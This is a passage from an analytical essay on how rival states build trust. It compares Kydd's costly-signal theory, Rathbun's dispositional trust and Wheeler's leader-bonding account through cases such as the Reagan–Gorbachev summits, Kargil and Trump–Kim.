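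In another experiment, Don Casler and Dylan Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans to judge an international treaty, some of them after considering the viewpoint of China's or India's leader. Considering that viewpoint made people more cooperative only if they had certain partisan leanings, according to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* on The Journal of Politics Blog.

One reason for these results may be that people try to understand others' fears but get them wrong. Landau-Wells asked half of 839 Americans why climate change or illegal immigration worried them, using a list of nine possible harms. The other half guessed what worried people would say. Guessers who thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance. Those who did not gave plausible answers less often than random guessing would have, though their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random ones. Asking guessers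 to think first about the worried group's emotions did not significantly help.

These were fellow citizens with no reason to deceive anyone, and rival governments are presumably harder to understand. The result poses a difficulty for Booth and Wheeler's idea, because the problem in a security dilemma is that A does not see its own exercise as dangerous.

These findings are still relevant to leaders, even though the subjects were not leaders themselves. Kertzer's review of 162 pairs of experimental results found that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites and ordinary people make decisions. A better reason for caution is that a survey prompt takes minutes, while Gorbachev had spent years discussing these ideas with his advisers. Baker argues that empathy between enemies is usually deliberate and slow. He links Obama administration officials' growing understanding of Iran to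 the policy changes that unblocked the nuclear negotiations. Because most accounts credit economic sanctions, he presents this link as a reason for further research, not as proven.

### Can an expansionist state exploit it?

The obvious danger is that an aggressor will pretend to be afraid, which is as easy as making a promise. Hitler complained that enemies encircled Germany and that the peace treaty of 1919 had wronged it. Many British politicians thought his complaints were partly justified, which made them slower to resist when he rearmed.

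Booth and Wheeler's defenders can reply that security dilemma sensibility means recognising that a rival *might* be afraid. By that definition, a leader who is sure the rival is afraid lacks the sensibility, because he or she has stopped considering other motives. Wheeler says that the sensibility helps to ease a conflict when both sides would reciprocate cooperation rather than exploit it. Rosato would answer that leaders cannot know whether a rival would reciprocate, while Baker and Kydd argue that leaders do not need certainty.

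The reply works best where a government can calm a frightened rival without helping a greedy one. The 1986 Stockholm agreement, for instance, required governments to give 42 days' notice of large manoeuvres in Europe and to let foreign observers watch the largest. This made it easier to recognise an exercise and harder to hide an attack. The rule applied to troops in the field, so it would not have covered a staff exercise like Able Archer.

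Cancelling an exercise is riskier. After meeting the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, in June 2018, President Donald Trump suspended the annual American exercises with South Korea, calling them "very provocative". He had not consulted South Korea, Japan or even the Pentagon. Wheeler considers the suspension a plausible case of security dilemma sensibility, though Trump also mentioned the money it would save. Kim refrained from nuclear and long-range missile tests, but a second summit failed, and a few months later he tested a short-range missile.

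Americans disagree about whether China is acting out of fear and could be reassured. Van Jackson, a former Pentagon official, wants both governments to take the risk of a spiral seriously. But in Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, he also worries that neither may have defensive intentions. If neither does, each government could understand the other's fear perfectly and find it justified.

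## Are some leaders readier than others to trust a rival?

The perspective-taking experiments suggest that people interpret a rival's conduct through views they already hold. Some of those views are about the rival, while others may reflect the person's own disposition. Dispositional trust is a general readiness to trust others that a leader has before the relationship begins.

### Disposition and judgement

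Suppose two candidates want to be president of state A. One thinks most governments keep their word, and puts the chance that an unfamiliar state is a security seeker at 60 per cent. The other expects most governments to cheat, and puts it at 20 per cent. They differ in disposition. Both then learn of four friendly acts by state B, each twice as likely to come from a security seeker as from an expansionist. The trusting candidate should now put the chance that B is a security seeker at 96 per cent, and the suspicious one at 80 per cent. These are judgements about B, and on the payoffs used earlier both are high enough to justify cooperating. Without this evidence, only the trusting candidate would have cooperated.

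Disposition should therefore matter most when evidence is thin or ambiguous. The political scientist Brian Rathbun thinks it matters a good deal. His *Before Hegemony* (2011) distinguishes strategic trust, which rests on information about another state's interests and is close to Kydd's idea of trust, from generalised trust, an ideological belief about how trustworthy others are in general. Rationalist scholars usually hold that states create international organisations to overcome their distrust of each other. Rathbun argues that trust comes before the organisations, because leaders with generalised trust expect others to reciprocate and so will bind their countries without full guarantees.

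Rathbun's *Trust in International Cooperation* argues that beliefs about whether others can be trusted explain why American liberals have generally favoured multilateral commitments more than conservatives have. One of its examples is the League of Nations, whose covenant committed members to defend each other against attack. In 1919 no American senator could be sure that the other members would do their part. President Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, accepted the risk. Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the Senate's Republicans, insisted on reservations that would let Congress decide each time whether to act, and the Senate rejected the treaty. Lodge also detested Wilson and wanted to protect the Senate's powers, so distrust of other countries is not the only possible explanation for his position.

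Rathbun's main cases concern partners. In 1919 Lodge worried that friendly countries would drag the United States into their wars or leave it to do the fighting. A president who signs a missile treaty with Moscow worries that an enemy will cheat, and he has a lot of information about that enemy. Presidents of both parties reached agreements with the Soviet Union, whereas Rathbun's argument, applied unchanged to enemies, implies that Democrats should have reached most of them. Republicans signed SALT I and the INF Treaty, Democrats signed the test ban and SALT II, and the wartime alliance broke down under Truman, a Democrat.

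A bargaining experiment by Kertzer and Rathbun suggests why a generous disposition may matter less against an enemy. People who cared about fairness did not press their advantage as hard as selfish players did, but when the other side was consistently selfish, they began to behave just like the selfish players. The two researchers found a similar pattern in British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars. This is only indirect evidence about trust, because caring about fairness differs from expecting others to be fair.

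### Scoring distrust from speech

Researchers assess presidents' personalities at a distance, mostly from what they say. The best-known method, developed by the political psychologist Margaret Hermann, scores leaders on seven traits, including "distrust of others". A coder, or now a computer program, finds each reference to people and groups outside the leader's own circle and marks those that express doubt, wariness or a fear of harm. The score is the percentage of references that are marked. If a president mentions outsiders 200 times and sounds suspicious in 70 of them, he scores 35 per cent.

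That score may depend more on his subject than on his character. Suppose 100 of the 200 references are to the Soviet Union, 60 of them suspicious, and the other 100 are to everyone else, 10 of them suspicious. The next year, after a crisis has passed, only 20 of his 200 references are to the Soviet Union. If his attitudes haven't changed, 12 of those and 18 of the other 180 will be suspicious, and his score will fall from 35 to 15 per cent. A score based on speeches about Moscow also can't explain his policy towards Moscow, because it already includes the judgement it is supposed to explain. Researchers can avoid the problem by using what he said on other subjects, or before he took office.

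The introduction to a symposium on American presidents, *Issues in assessing psychological characteristics at a distance* (2000), lists further difficulties. Public words may differ from private ones, prepared remarks from spontaneous ones, and a leader's views from those of his advisers. Hermann prefers interviews because a leader answering questions cannot rely on a speechwriter. Reagan's case shows how much the choice of text can matter. In April 1981, while publicly accusing Soviet leaders of being ready to lie and cheat, he wrote Brezhnev a warm letter by hand about the hopes of ordinary people in both countries.

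Small samples also make the scores less reliable. With 200 references, chance alone could move a score of 35 per cent by about seven points either way, so many apparent differences between leaders may not be real. In a working paper, Kertzer and Mitsuru Mukaigawara assembled 30,593 texts for the 14 presidents from Truman to Joe Biden. They recommend setting a minimum quantity of text for each leader, reporting the margin of uncertainty and choosing a sensible group of leaders for comparison, and they show that following such rules changes the conclusions.

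### Leaders who faced similar Soviet conduct

A simpler approach is to compare leaders who dealt with much the same Soviet behaviour. The comparison between Roosevelt and Truman seems at first to support the view that a leader's disposition matters. William Bullitt, a former ambassador to Moscow, claimed in 1948 that Roosevelt had told him he had a hunch that Stalin would respond to generosity. Bullitt was by then a fierce critic of Roosevelt's policy, which makes his account less reliable. Truman, by contrast, scolded Molotov over Poland eleven days after taking office.

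Roosevelt and Truman behaved more alike than this suggests. In September 1944 Roosevelt agreed with Churchill to keep the atomic bomb secret from Moscow, which suggests that his trust in Stalin had limits. In July 1945 Truman wrote in his diary that he could deal with Stalin, whom he thought honest. Six months later he complained that he was tired of "babying the Soviets". His character can't have changed much in half a year, but Soviet conduct in Eastern Europe and Iran had given him new reasons for suspicion. Kydd's account of falling trust fits this change better than a theory of disposition does.

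Eisenhower and Dulles make a better comparison, because they served together and read the same reports. Dulles distrusted summits and advised Eisenhower to look stern in photographs with Soviet leaders at Geneva in July 1955. Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies" there, under which each country would let the other's aircraft photograph its military sites. Khrushchev dismissed it as spying. The offer was less risky for Eisenhower than it looked, because Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about the United States from its published newspapers and maps.

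Eisenhower was clearly readier than Dulles to meet the Soviet leaders, and he invited Khrushchev to the United States within weeks of Dulles's death in 1959. But he kept Dulles in office for six years and shared his demand for Soviet deeds before talks. Public opinion also seems to have encouraged the administration to respond to Soviet overtures. The two men's dispositions probably explain their difference in tone better than they explain the policy they made together.

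A researcher rating leaders' trust from their 1983 speeches would probably have scored Reagan as more distrustful than Bush, yet Reagan was quicker to deal with Gorbachev. In May 1988 he told reporters in Moscow that the "evil empire" belonged to another era. Bush took office six weeks after Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men, whether or not the West responded. Bush ordered a policy review that lasted for months, and did not hold a summit with Gorbachev until December 1989.

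Bush thus had stronger evidence of Soviet goodwill than Reagan did and acted on it more slowly. This fits a cautious disposition, but it also fits other explanations. Reagan had built a relationship with Gorbachev over four summits. Bush faced harder questions, about armies in Europe and then about Germany, where a mistake would have done more harm. He also relied on Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, who suspected that Gorbachev was trying to divide the Western alliance.

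Advisers like Scowcroft measurably affect policy. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish, or inclined to use force, each of 1,134 officials was. Confrontational policies became more likely as hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own disposition. A trusting president with a suspicious cabinet may therefore act much like a suspicious president.

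### Did the more trusting leaders move first?

Gorbachev is the best example of a trusting leader who moved first. Less than five months after taking office, he unilaterally paused Soviet nuclear tests, and he kept the pause going for a year and a half even though the United States did not join it.

Malenkov, who offered in 1953 to settle every dispute by agreement, had spent years at Stalin's court, where trusting people was dangerous. Nixon had built his career on anti-communism and was notoriously suspicious of almost everyone, but he went to both Beijing and Moscow in 1972. A hawk may be freer to make a gesture, because opponents who would call a dove naive find it harder to say the same of him. Trusting leaders want to make the first move, but suspicious ones can do so at less political risk, and this weakens any link between a leader's disposition and who goes first.

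There are too few leaders to settle the question statistically. Judging from the cases, a leader's disposition affected how much evidence he wanted and how warmly he spoke, but it did not reliably predict whether he would take the first step.

### Hawks and doves read the same act

Experiments can hold the rival's conduct constant, which historical cases never quite do. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) used the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in two survey experiments on how members of the American public interpret such concessions. Under the agreement, Iran gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and put roughly two thirds of its centrifuges out of use in exchange for relief from sanctions.

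The Americans who needed reassurance least were the most likely to think better of Iran after its concessions, so the concessions left Americans more divided. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's general outlook and to find fault with information that does not. When Iran ships its uranium abroad, for example, doves find this reassuring, while hawks wonder how much it has kept.

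Leaders also seem to judge signals by their general outlook on foreign policy. Kertzer, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Jonathan Renshon tested members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, on signals of resolve, which show that a state is willing to fight. Some were public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon, and others were military preparations that cost money at once. Both kinds worked on the legislators and on the public. How credible legislators found a signal depended much more on their outlook than on their military or political experience. People who expect the worst believe threats more easily than reassurances, so these results may not apply exactly to peace offers.

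Group discussion does not remove the problem. In another of Kertzer's experiments, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. In three further experiments, groups were just as prone as individuals to biases such as reactive devaluation, whether or not one member was in charge.

### Are these only different starting beliefs?

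Kydd's model lets a state work out how large a gesture must be to separate security seekers from expansionists. Yoder and Haynes point out that this establishes only objective credibility, meaning that a security seeker is more likely than an expansionist to make the gesture. Subjective credibility is how much the gesture changes observers' minds. If it changes the minds of hawks and doves by different amounts, a sender who knows only what it gives up or risks by making the gesture cannot tell what the gesture will achieve.

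Kydd could reply that hawks and doves start from different beliefs, which his theory already allows. He shows that his main results survive when the two sides begin with unequal trust. Different starting beliefs can also widen a disagreement for a time. Suppose a dove gives a 60 per cent chance that Iran is a security seeker and a hawk gives 10 per cent, and both see a concession that a security seeker would be three times as likely to make as a state with other aims. The dove should move to 82 per cent and the hawk to 25, which widens the gap from 50 points to 57. After three more such concessions the dove would be at 99 per cent and the hawk at 90. A study that measures opinion after one concession can therefore find polarisation even among people who treat the evidence alike.

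Different starting beliefs cannot explain everything, though. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory game, the researchers told players the odds that a partner was a security seeker, yet players who had defected raised their trust less than others did after seeing a partner cooperate. Starting beliefs also cannot explain negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than equally informative good news. Someone with little trust should still revise it upwards after a friendly act as readily as downwards after a hostile one. Being exploited may do more harm than missing a deal, which is a reason to act cautiously, but it does not make the friendly act less informative.

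Kydd could extend his reply by saying that hawks also disagree about what an expansionist stands to gain. This keeps hawks rational but makes the theory somewhat less useful. In the launcher example, with trust at 10 per cent, a trial had to be between 0.2 and 0.25 times the size of the main treaty. If a hawkish minister thinks successful cheating would be worth 3 to an expansionist instead of 2, only a trial of at least about 0.27 times that size will convince him, and a security seeker would not risk offering one that large.

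## Can meetings between two leaders create trust?

If hawks and doves draw different conclusions from the same concession, a leader cannot know how much a concession will persuade the other side. Wheeler therefore thinks that trust has to come first, and that enemies build it mainly by meeting in person.

### How the bond forms

Suppose the leaders of states A and B meet for the first time. On Wheeler's account, for trust to develop, A's leader must come with security dilemma sensibility, which means being aware of B's fear and of A's part in causing it. A's leader must also begin to see B's leader as a person who has colleagues to satisfy and does not want his country destroyed, rather than as the representative of a hostile system.

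Meeting B's leader in person gives A's leader what Wheeler calls an index of trustworthiness. The idea comes from Jervis, who in 1970 distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a message anyone can send, such as a promise. An index is behaviour that seems too closely tied to a person's character or intentions for anyone to fake. If B's leader becomes visibly upset while describing the last war, A's leader may treat that as an index.

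If both leaders find such evidence and discover that they share some interests, a bond can form. A's leader then starts to care about B's security for its own sake, so he may no longer want a missile that would frighten B. In the fullest form of the bond, he stops calculating whether B's leader will cheat. When B announces a cut in its forces, he takes it as a peaceful step.

Kydd would put the gesture first and say that it produces the trust. His model also keeps each state's preferences fixed, whereas Wheeler thinks a meeting can change what the leaders want.

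In the 2019 roundtable edited by Jervis and colleagues, Wheeler named two kinds of evidence for a bond between two leaders: they express it in words, and they don't calculate risk in dealing with each other. Their governments may keep planning for war without contradicting the theory, which is reasonable because generals plan for many contingencies.

Some meetings go badly, as Kennedy and Khrushchev's did in Vienna. Wheeler and Holmes have used the sociologist Randall Collins's theory to explain why some meetings go well and others don't. Collins argued that people bond when they are physically together, keep outsiders away, attend to the same thing and share a mood.

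### What can a leader learn from a face?

Holmes also offers an explanation from neuroscience. In the early 1990s, Italian researchers found mirror neurons in macaque monkeys. These brain cells fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Holmes argues that a similar system in humans lets one leader simulate what another is doing and feeling, and so gain an intuition about the other's intentions that he could not get from a letter.

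Neuroscientists dispute how much mirror neurons explain. In the monkey experiments, the animals watched simple actions, such as a hand grasping food, and recognising a grasp is very different from knowing whether a government will keep a treaty for ten years. Most human evidence comes from brain scans, which cannot easily show whether mirroring produces understanding or only accompanies it. Some people who cannot perform an action because of a brain injury can still understand it when others do it.

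Leaders can also misjudge each other in person. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, returned from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. In experiments, people distinguish lies from the truth only about 54 per cent of the time. Suppose A's leader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B's leader is sincere, and judges both honest and dishonest people correctly 54 per cent of the time. If B's leader seems sincere, A's leader should raise that estimate only to about 44 per cent.

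Holmes's case for diplomacy does not depend entirely on mirror neurons. Most lie-detection experiments use short recordings of strangers, while leaders at a summit can ask awkward questions for hours and compare the answers with what the other government does next. But this makes the meeting a source of information, and Kydd's theory can explain that without a personal bond between the leaders.

### Geneva, November 1985

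Reagan and Gorbachev knew much about each other's fears before they met, as Savranskaya (2014) shows in *Bringing Down the Walls*, an essay based on their letters and Soviet records. When Gorbachev accepted Reagan's invitation in March 1985, he suggested that they did not need to sign any major document. In April, Reagan wrote that he was struck by Gorbachev's belief that the American missile defence programme had an offensive purpose. Gorbachev replied in June that he feared weapons that could attack from space.

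Some Americans also worked against a deal. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, hardliners leaked a letter from the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, on the day Reagan left for Geneva. The letter warned Reagan against any agreement that would restrain missile defence.

The White House's *Reagan-Gorbachev Meetings in Geneva* (1985) lists three private meetings, four plenary sessions and two dinners on 19 and 20 November. Reagan began the first private meeting by telling Gorbachev that they could really talk now. That afternoon, after an argument about missile defence, he took Gorbachev to a pool house in the grounds, where they talked from 3.40 to 4.45 with only their interpreters present, according to the American record in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1985). In a speech to Congress on 21 November, reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for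 History and New Media, Reagan said that about five of the more than 15 hours of meetings had been one on one, and that these were the best part.

Neither man gave way on missile defence, but they declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and that neither country would seek military superiority. Chernyaev wrote in his diary that the arms race was going on as before but that he could see a turning point in international relations.

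Savranskaya argues that after Geneva, Gorbachev could no longer imagine Reagan launching a nuclear attack. In March 1986 he asked the Politburo, "Maybe we should stop being afraid of SDI?", referring to the Strategic Defense Initiative. But he was far from sure that Reagan would return a concession. In January he had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and the American government had rejected the plan. Chernyaev recalled that Gorbachev's advisers felt he had held out his hand and nobody had taken it.

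### Reykjavik, October 1986

The Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 made Gorbachev more impatient for disarmament, and he proposed another meeting. At Reykjavik he offered to halve strategic weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe, though not from Asia, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In return, he wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and to test missile defences only in laboratories. He also accepted the need for on-site inspection.

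The final session at Reykjavik is the best test of what the two men's relationship could make possible. In the Soviet record, published as the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, Reagan offered to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996. After some confusion about which weapons this covered, he asked whether they meant all nuclear weapons, including bombs and battlefield weapons. Gorbachev answered that they could list them all, and Shultz said, "Then let's do it."

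The agreement then failed over whether testing had to be confined to laboratories. Reagan believed the ABM Treaty allowed some testing elsewhere, and said critics at home would accuse him of breaking his promise to the American people if he accepted the limit. Gorbachev replied that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the United States test weapons in space while both sides gave up their missiles.

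Reagan then appealed to their relationship. He said Geneva had convinced him that the two of them had a personal contact no earlier leaders of their countries had shared, and he asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev said he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but not this one. Reagan told him, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway."

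This exchange does not fit Wheeler's theory well. Reagan treated the bond as a reason for Gorbachev to accept a risk, and when Gorbachev refused, Reagan doubted his good faith. Reagan also said he could not understand how Gorbachev could think the American president wanted a military advantage. Dulles had similarly assumed that Khrushchev knew American intentions were not aggressive. During the night, Arbatov had told the American negotiator Paul Nitze that accepting the American offer "would require an exceptional level of trust".

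Historians should be careful with the exact words of the session, because American officials prepared two versions of their own record. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1986) suggests that they were worried about how others would interpret the summit.

Gorbachev nevertheless thought better of Reagan afterwards. He told Dobrynin that he could work with him, and Chernyaev wrote that Gorbachev never again spoke to his advisers about Reagan as he had before. He now distinguished Reagan, whose motives he considered peaceful, from officials in Washington who he believed still wanted nuclear superiority. On 30 October he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union could accept missile defence tests in the air and at ground sites, though not in space. When Shevardnadze took this concession to Vienna a few days later, the Americans declined to discuss it.

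Wheeler sees Reykjavik as a crucial moment in the bonding of Reagan and Gorbachev. Kydd could say that Gorbachev simply learned that Reagan was less likely to be planning a first strike than he had thought, because Reagan had been ready to discuss abolishing nuclear weapons against the wishes of many of his own officials and allies.

### The INF Treaty, December 1987

Until 1987, Moscow had tied medium-range missiles to strategic weapons and missile defence in a single package, so the dispute over laboratories blocked agreement on all three. In February, Gorbachev separated medium-range missiles from missile defence. In April, he told Shultz that he would include the Oka, a new shorter-range Soviet missile, in the agreement. He had not consulted the Politburo or the military, and the defence ministry was angry. In June, Soviet negotiators accepted inspections of missile factories and storage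 sites. In July, Gorbachev offered to give up medium-range and shorter-range missiles in Asia as well as in Europe.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev would not have taken these steps without his new view of Reagan, though they do not claim that this view was enough by itself. They identify two kinds of vulnerability. Gorbachev's generals thought the concessions would let the United States exploit the Soviet Union. Reagan also might not have been able to deliver, because his party had lost control of the Senate in November 1986, he had less than two years left in office, and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran that helped to fund Nicaraguan rebels, had weakened him. If the talks had failed, hardliners in Moscow could have blamed Gorbachev for giving so much away.

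The American government gave Gorbachev little in return. In April 1987 he complained that its position amounted to extortion. But it did not exploit his concessions, and Wheeler and colleagues think this was enough to sustain his confidence. They cite Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, who recalled that the administration would not try to overthrow the Soviet system, would keep arms talks going despite other quarrels and would not gloat when Moscow gave way. Washington gave up little by showing this restraint, so an expansionist government could have done the same. The restraint therefore reassured Gorbachev more than it should have under Kydd's theory.

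The United States continued to demand inspection. When Reagan signed the treaty in Washington, he praised its verification rules as the most stringent in history, with each country's inspectors living on the other's territory. But Savranskaya notes that Soviet negotiators had by then proposed more intrusive checks than the American armed services would accept. At the same summit, in connection with the strategic weapons talks, Marshal Akhromeyev offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber, and Nitze held back. As in 1955, American officials were more willing to demand inspection than to accept it. Reagan may have trusted Gorbachev personally, but his government took few new risks because of that trust.

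The decision of February 1987 also has other possible explanations. Savranskaya gives some credit to Soviet scientists, including Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who did not believe the American missile shield would work. If they convinced Gorbachev, he could have stopped linking the two issues without trusting Reagan any more than before.

Soviet economic weakness is another possible explanation for the end of the Cold War. Wheeler and colleagues reply that Gorbachev's closest rivals for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have been more confrontational in the same circumstances. This is a good argument that Gorbachev mattered, but weaker evidence that his bond with Reagan did, because he was already determined to end the Cold War when he took office, eight months before they met.

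### Agreement without friendship, and friendship without agreement

Wheeler's other cases show how easily the process can fail. Prime Ministers Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan did not bond at their first two formal meetings, but Wheeler thinks they did at a private lunch during the United Nations General Assembly in September 1998, a few months after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Vajpayee travelled to Lahore in February 1999, and the two governments began a peace process. Within months, Pakistani troops had seized positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, and the two countries fought for weeks.

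Wheeler blames the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, who distrusted India and whom Sharif could not control. Musharraf later said that Sharif had known about the operation, but Sharif denied it. If Musharraf was right, Vajpayee had misjudged Sharif himself, and the case would show that a leader can form a bond with someone and still be wrong about his intentions.

Early in his presidency, Barack Obama approached Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but the two never met. That may explain why, as Wheeler finds, they did not trust each other. The United States and Iran still reached a nuclear agreement in 2015 through talks between their officials.

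In the 2019 roundtable, Janice Gross Stein, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, concluded from these results that Wheeler's theory may be elegant but largely irrelevant to international politics, because its conditions are so demanding. A simple calculation gives some support to her view. If a process needs all six of its steps to succeed, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance, it will succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. The true figure could be higher, since the steps probably help each other, as when a leader who sees his rival's fear more easily sees him as a person.

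She also cited the peace between Egypt and Israel, whose leaders disliked each other intensely. In November 1977, the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, flew to Jerusalem and spoke to the Israeli parliament while the two countries were still formally at war. Most senior Israeli leaders concluded that he really wanted peace, and they began to consider returning the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. After two years of hard bargaining, with a great deal of American help, Sadat and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, signed a treaty that has lasted ever since.

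Wheeler answers that Begin himself did not take the visit as proof of peaceful intentions, which is why Carter had to mediate, though the visit helped make that mediation possible. With this reply, Wheeler keeps his claim about Begin but concedes most of Stein's argument. Sadat's costly signal persuaded enough other Israelis to open negotiations, and the treaty did not require the two leaders to trust each other. It limited the forces Egypt could keep in Sinai and put foreign observers there, so neither side had to rely only on the other's goodwill.

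**Trump and Kim.** Stein's other example is a contrasting case. After meeting Kim Jong-un in Singapore in June 2018, Donald Trump spoke of a "very special bond" and said he trusted him. South Korean officials reported that Kim had "unwavering trust" in Trump. Even when Kim tested short-range missiles after the two leaders' second summit failed, Trump said he saw no breach of trust. He left office in January 2021 without a nuclear agreement, and North Korea resumed testing intercontinental missiles in 2022.

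In 2019 Wheeler thought it was too early to judge whether Trump and Kim had formed a real bond, because nobody outside the two governments could compare the leaders' public words with private records. He said it might have been what he and Holmes call fake bonding. Both leaders might have been pretending, or Kim might have flattered Trump to win concessions he could exploit. Wheeler also thought a pretended bond could become real over time.

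Er-Win Tan's review of *Trusting Enemies* is even more sceptical that the two leaders trusted each other. He suggests that Kim was playing for time until Trump left office, while Trump probably wanted a Nobel Peace Prize. The possibility that leaders fake their bond is a serious problem for Wheeler's theory, because a bond is useful as an index of trustworthiness only if it is hard to fake. Warmth that leaders can fake is closer to a promise than to a costly signal.

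Wheeler's broader reply to Stein is that bonding and calculation can exist together. He cites George H. W. Bush, who came to like Gorbachev but continued to weigh the risk that Gorbachev would use force in the Baltic republics. This makes Wheeler's theory less narrow but harder to tell apart from Kydd's, because a president who likes his counterpart and still calculates the odds may just have better information.

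### From two people to two states

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, asked in the roundtable how a bond between leaders spreads to their countries. Wheeler's book has a chapter on security communities, groups of states that no longer expect to fight each other, but she found that its evidence was about pairs of leaders. Wheeler replied that he had shown how other officials could help a relationship or wreck it, as Musharraf did, but acknowledged that spreading trust beyond the leaders was an unsolved problem. He also accepted her criticism that the theory does not predict which leaders will bond.

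She also suspected that Wheeler's reasoning was circular, because he says that leaders must bond before they can read signals accurately, but also that they need an index of trustworthiness before they can bond. He answered that the index consists of cues leaders pick up when they meet, while signals are acts of state such as Sadat's journey. This distinction removes the circularity, but it makes the theory depend heavily on how well leaders read those cues.

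Tan adds that leaders may never meet, because officials fear that talking to an enemy will look weak. He also thinks that a leader must consider how the other country will behave under a different leader. The first Trump administration withdrew from Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, so another government dealing with Washington might reasonably ask whether friendship with a president will still matter after the next election.

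The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed, remained in force until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. For most of that time neither man held office, so other officials must have had their own reasons to keep it.

Some scholars therefore read Geneva as a display of trust in the international order rather than the start of a friendship. They argue that a summit works only because people take for granted that states exist, that they will still exist next year and that a leader's word can commit his country. Similarly, a shopkeeper accepts a banknote without knowing whether the customer is honest, because he expects others to accept it too. On this view, Reagan and Gorbachev's rapport mattered because the public saw their handshake as one between their countries.

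Several details of the summit fit this reading. Reagan's staff had planned the fireside setting for the photographers, and American officials had prepared the proposal for return visits before the talk in the pool house. At the closing ceremony, the foreign ministers signed an agreement in front of both countries' flags. Fewer Americans expected a nuclear war as the summits went on.

The polls are weak evidence, since people may have become calmer because the actual danger was falling. People were presumably as confident that states exist during the war scare of 1983 as in 1985, so that confidence cannot explain why relations improved. But it does help explain how a conversation between two men could bind millions who had not heard it. If Reagan and Gorbachev had only been doing each other favours, their successors would have had little reason to continue.

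## Which account best explains the end of the Cold War?

George H. W. Bush continued Reagan's engagement with the Soviet Union, but only after a pause of several months. By then the Soviet government had freed dissidents, begun to reform itself, left Afghanistan and promised to cut its army. Within two more years it had given up control of its allies in Eastern Europe and accepted a united Germany inside NATO. Under each theory of trust, American opinion should have shifted at a different point in this sequence, so the dates when it did shift can help show which theory fits best.

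### What each account expects

The political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) offer a rival explanation that does not depend on trust. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, they argue that economic decline pushed Soviet leaders into retreat, and that each side's beliefs about the other's motives mattered much less.

| Account | What should have happened | What would count against it |
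|---|---|---|
| Costly signals (Kydd) | American views moved after large Soviet concessions, in proportion to them | Big shifts after cheap gestures, or none after expensive ones |
| Leaders' bonds (Wheeler) | Views moved after meetings, mostly among those present | Views that moved without a meeting, or stayed put after one |
| Missed opportunities (Larson) | Once suspicion lifted, governments signed agreements long on offer | Agreements that had to wait for new terms |
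| Domestic reform (McManus and her co-authors) | Trust rose with change inside the Soviet Union, before arms agreements | Arms agreements signed before anyone believed in the reforms |
| Soviet decline (Brooks and Wohlforth) | Moscow retreated as its resources ran short | Concessions that saved no money, or came before the shortage |

Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) provides the most detailed evidence on American views. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, covering Reagan's second term and two other cases. She argues that leaders give most weight to vivid information, such as their impressions from a meeting, and to evidence that fits their own theories, while intelligence agencies count weapons because they are organised to do so. If she is right, officials who saw the same Soviet act should often have disagreed about it.

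### Dissidents, reforms and missiles, 1986–87

Reagan's summits with Gorbachev at Geneva and Reykjavik changed his opinion of Gorbachev more than his opinion of the Soviet state. By the end of 1986 he had begun to see a better attitude in Gorbachev's policies. But he still said he had "no illusions about the Soviets or their ultimate intentions", and Yarhi-Milo finds that he regarded those intentions as expansionist until mid-1987.

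In December 1986, Gorbachev telephoned Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and Nobel Peace Prize winner whom Brezhnev's government had exiled to Gorky, and told him he could return to Moscow. Over the next year the authorities freed other political prisoners and allowed many more Soviet Jews to emigrate, and newspapers printed what censors had long forbidden.

McManus and her co-authors argue that trust-building began with these changes, which were less risky than cutting arms, rather than with the INF Treaty, as Kydd holds. Gorbachev expected glasnost, his policy of openness, to reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient, and Washington could do little to prevent either benefit. They cite Shultz, who wrote that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics, and Matlock, who thought that Shevardnadze's changing attitude to human rights did most to persuade Shultz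 that he and Shevardnadze had compatible goals.

The releases may have depended on Washington more than this argument allows. Savranskaya reports that before Reykjavik, Gorbachev was willing to free Sakharov and another prominent prisoner, Yuri Orlov, as long as nobody publicly linked the decision to American demands. If he freed them partly to please Reagan, part of the benefit depended on how Reagan responded.

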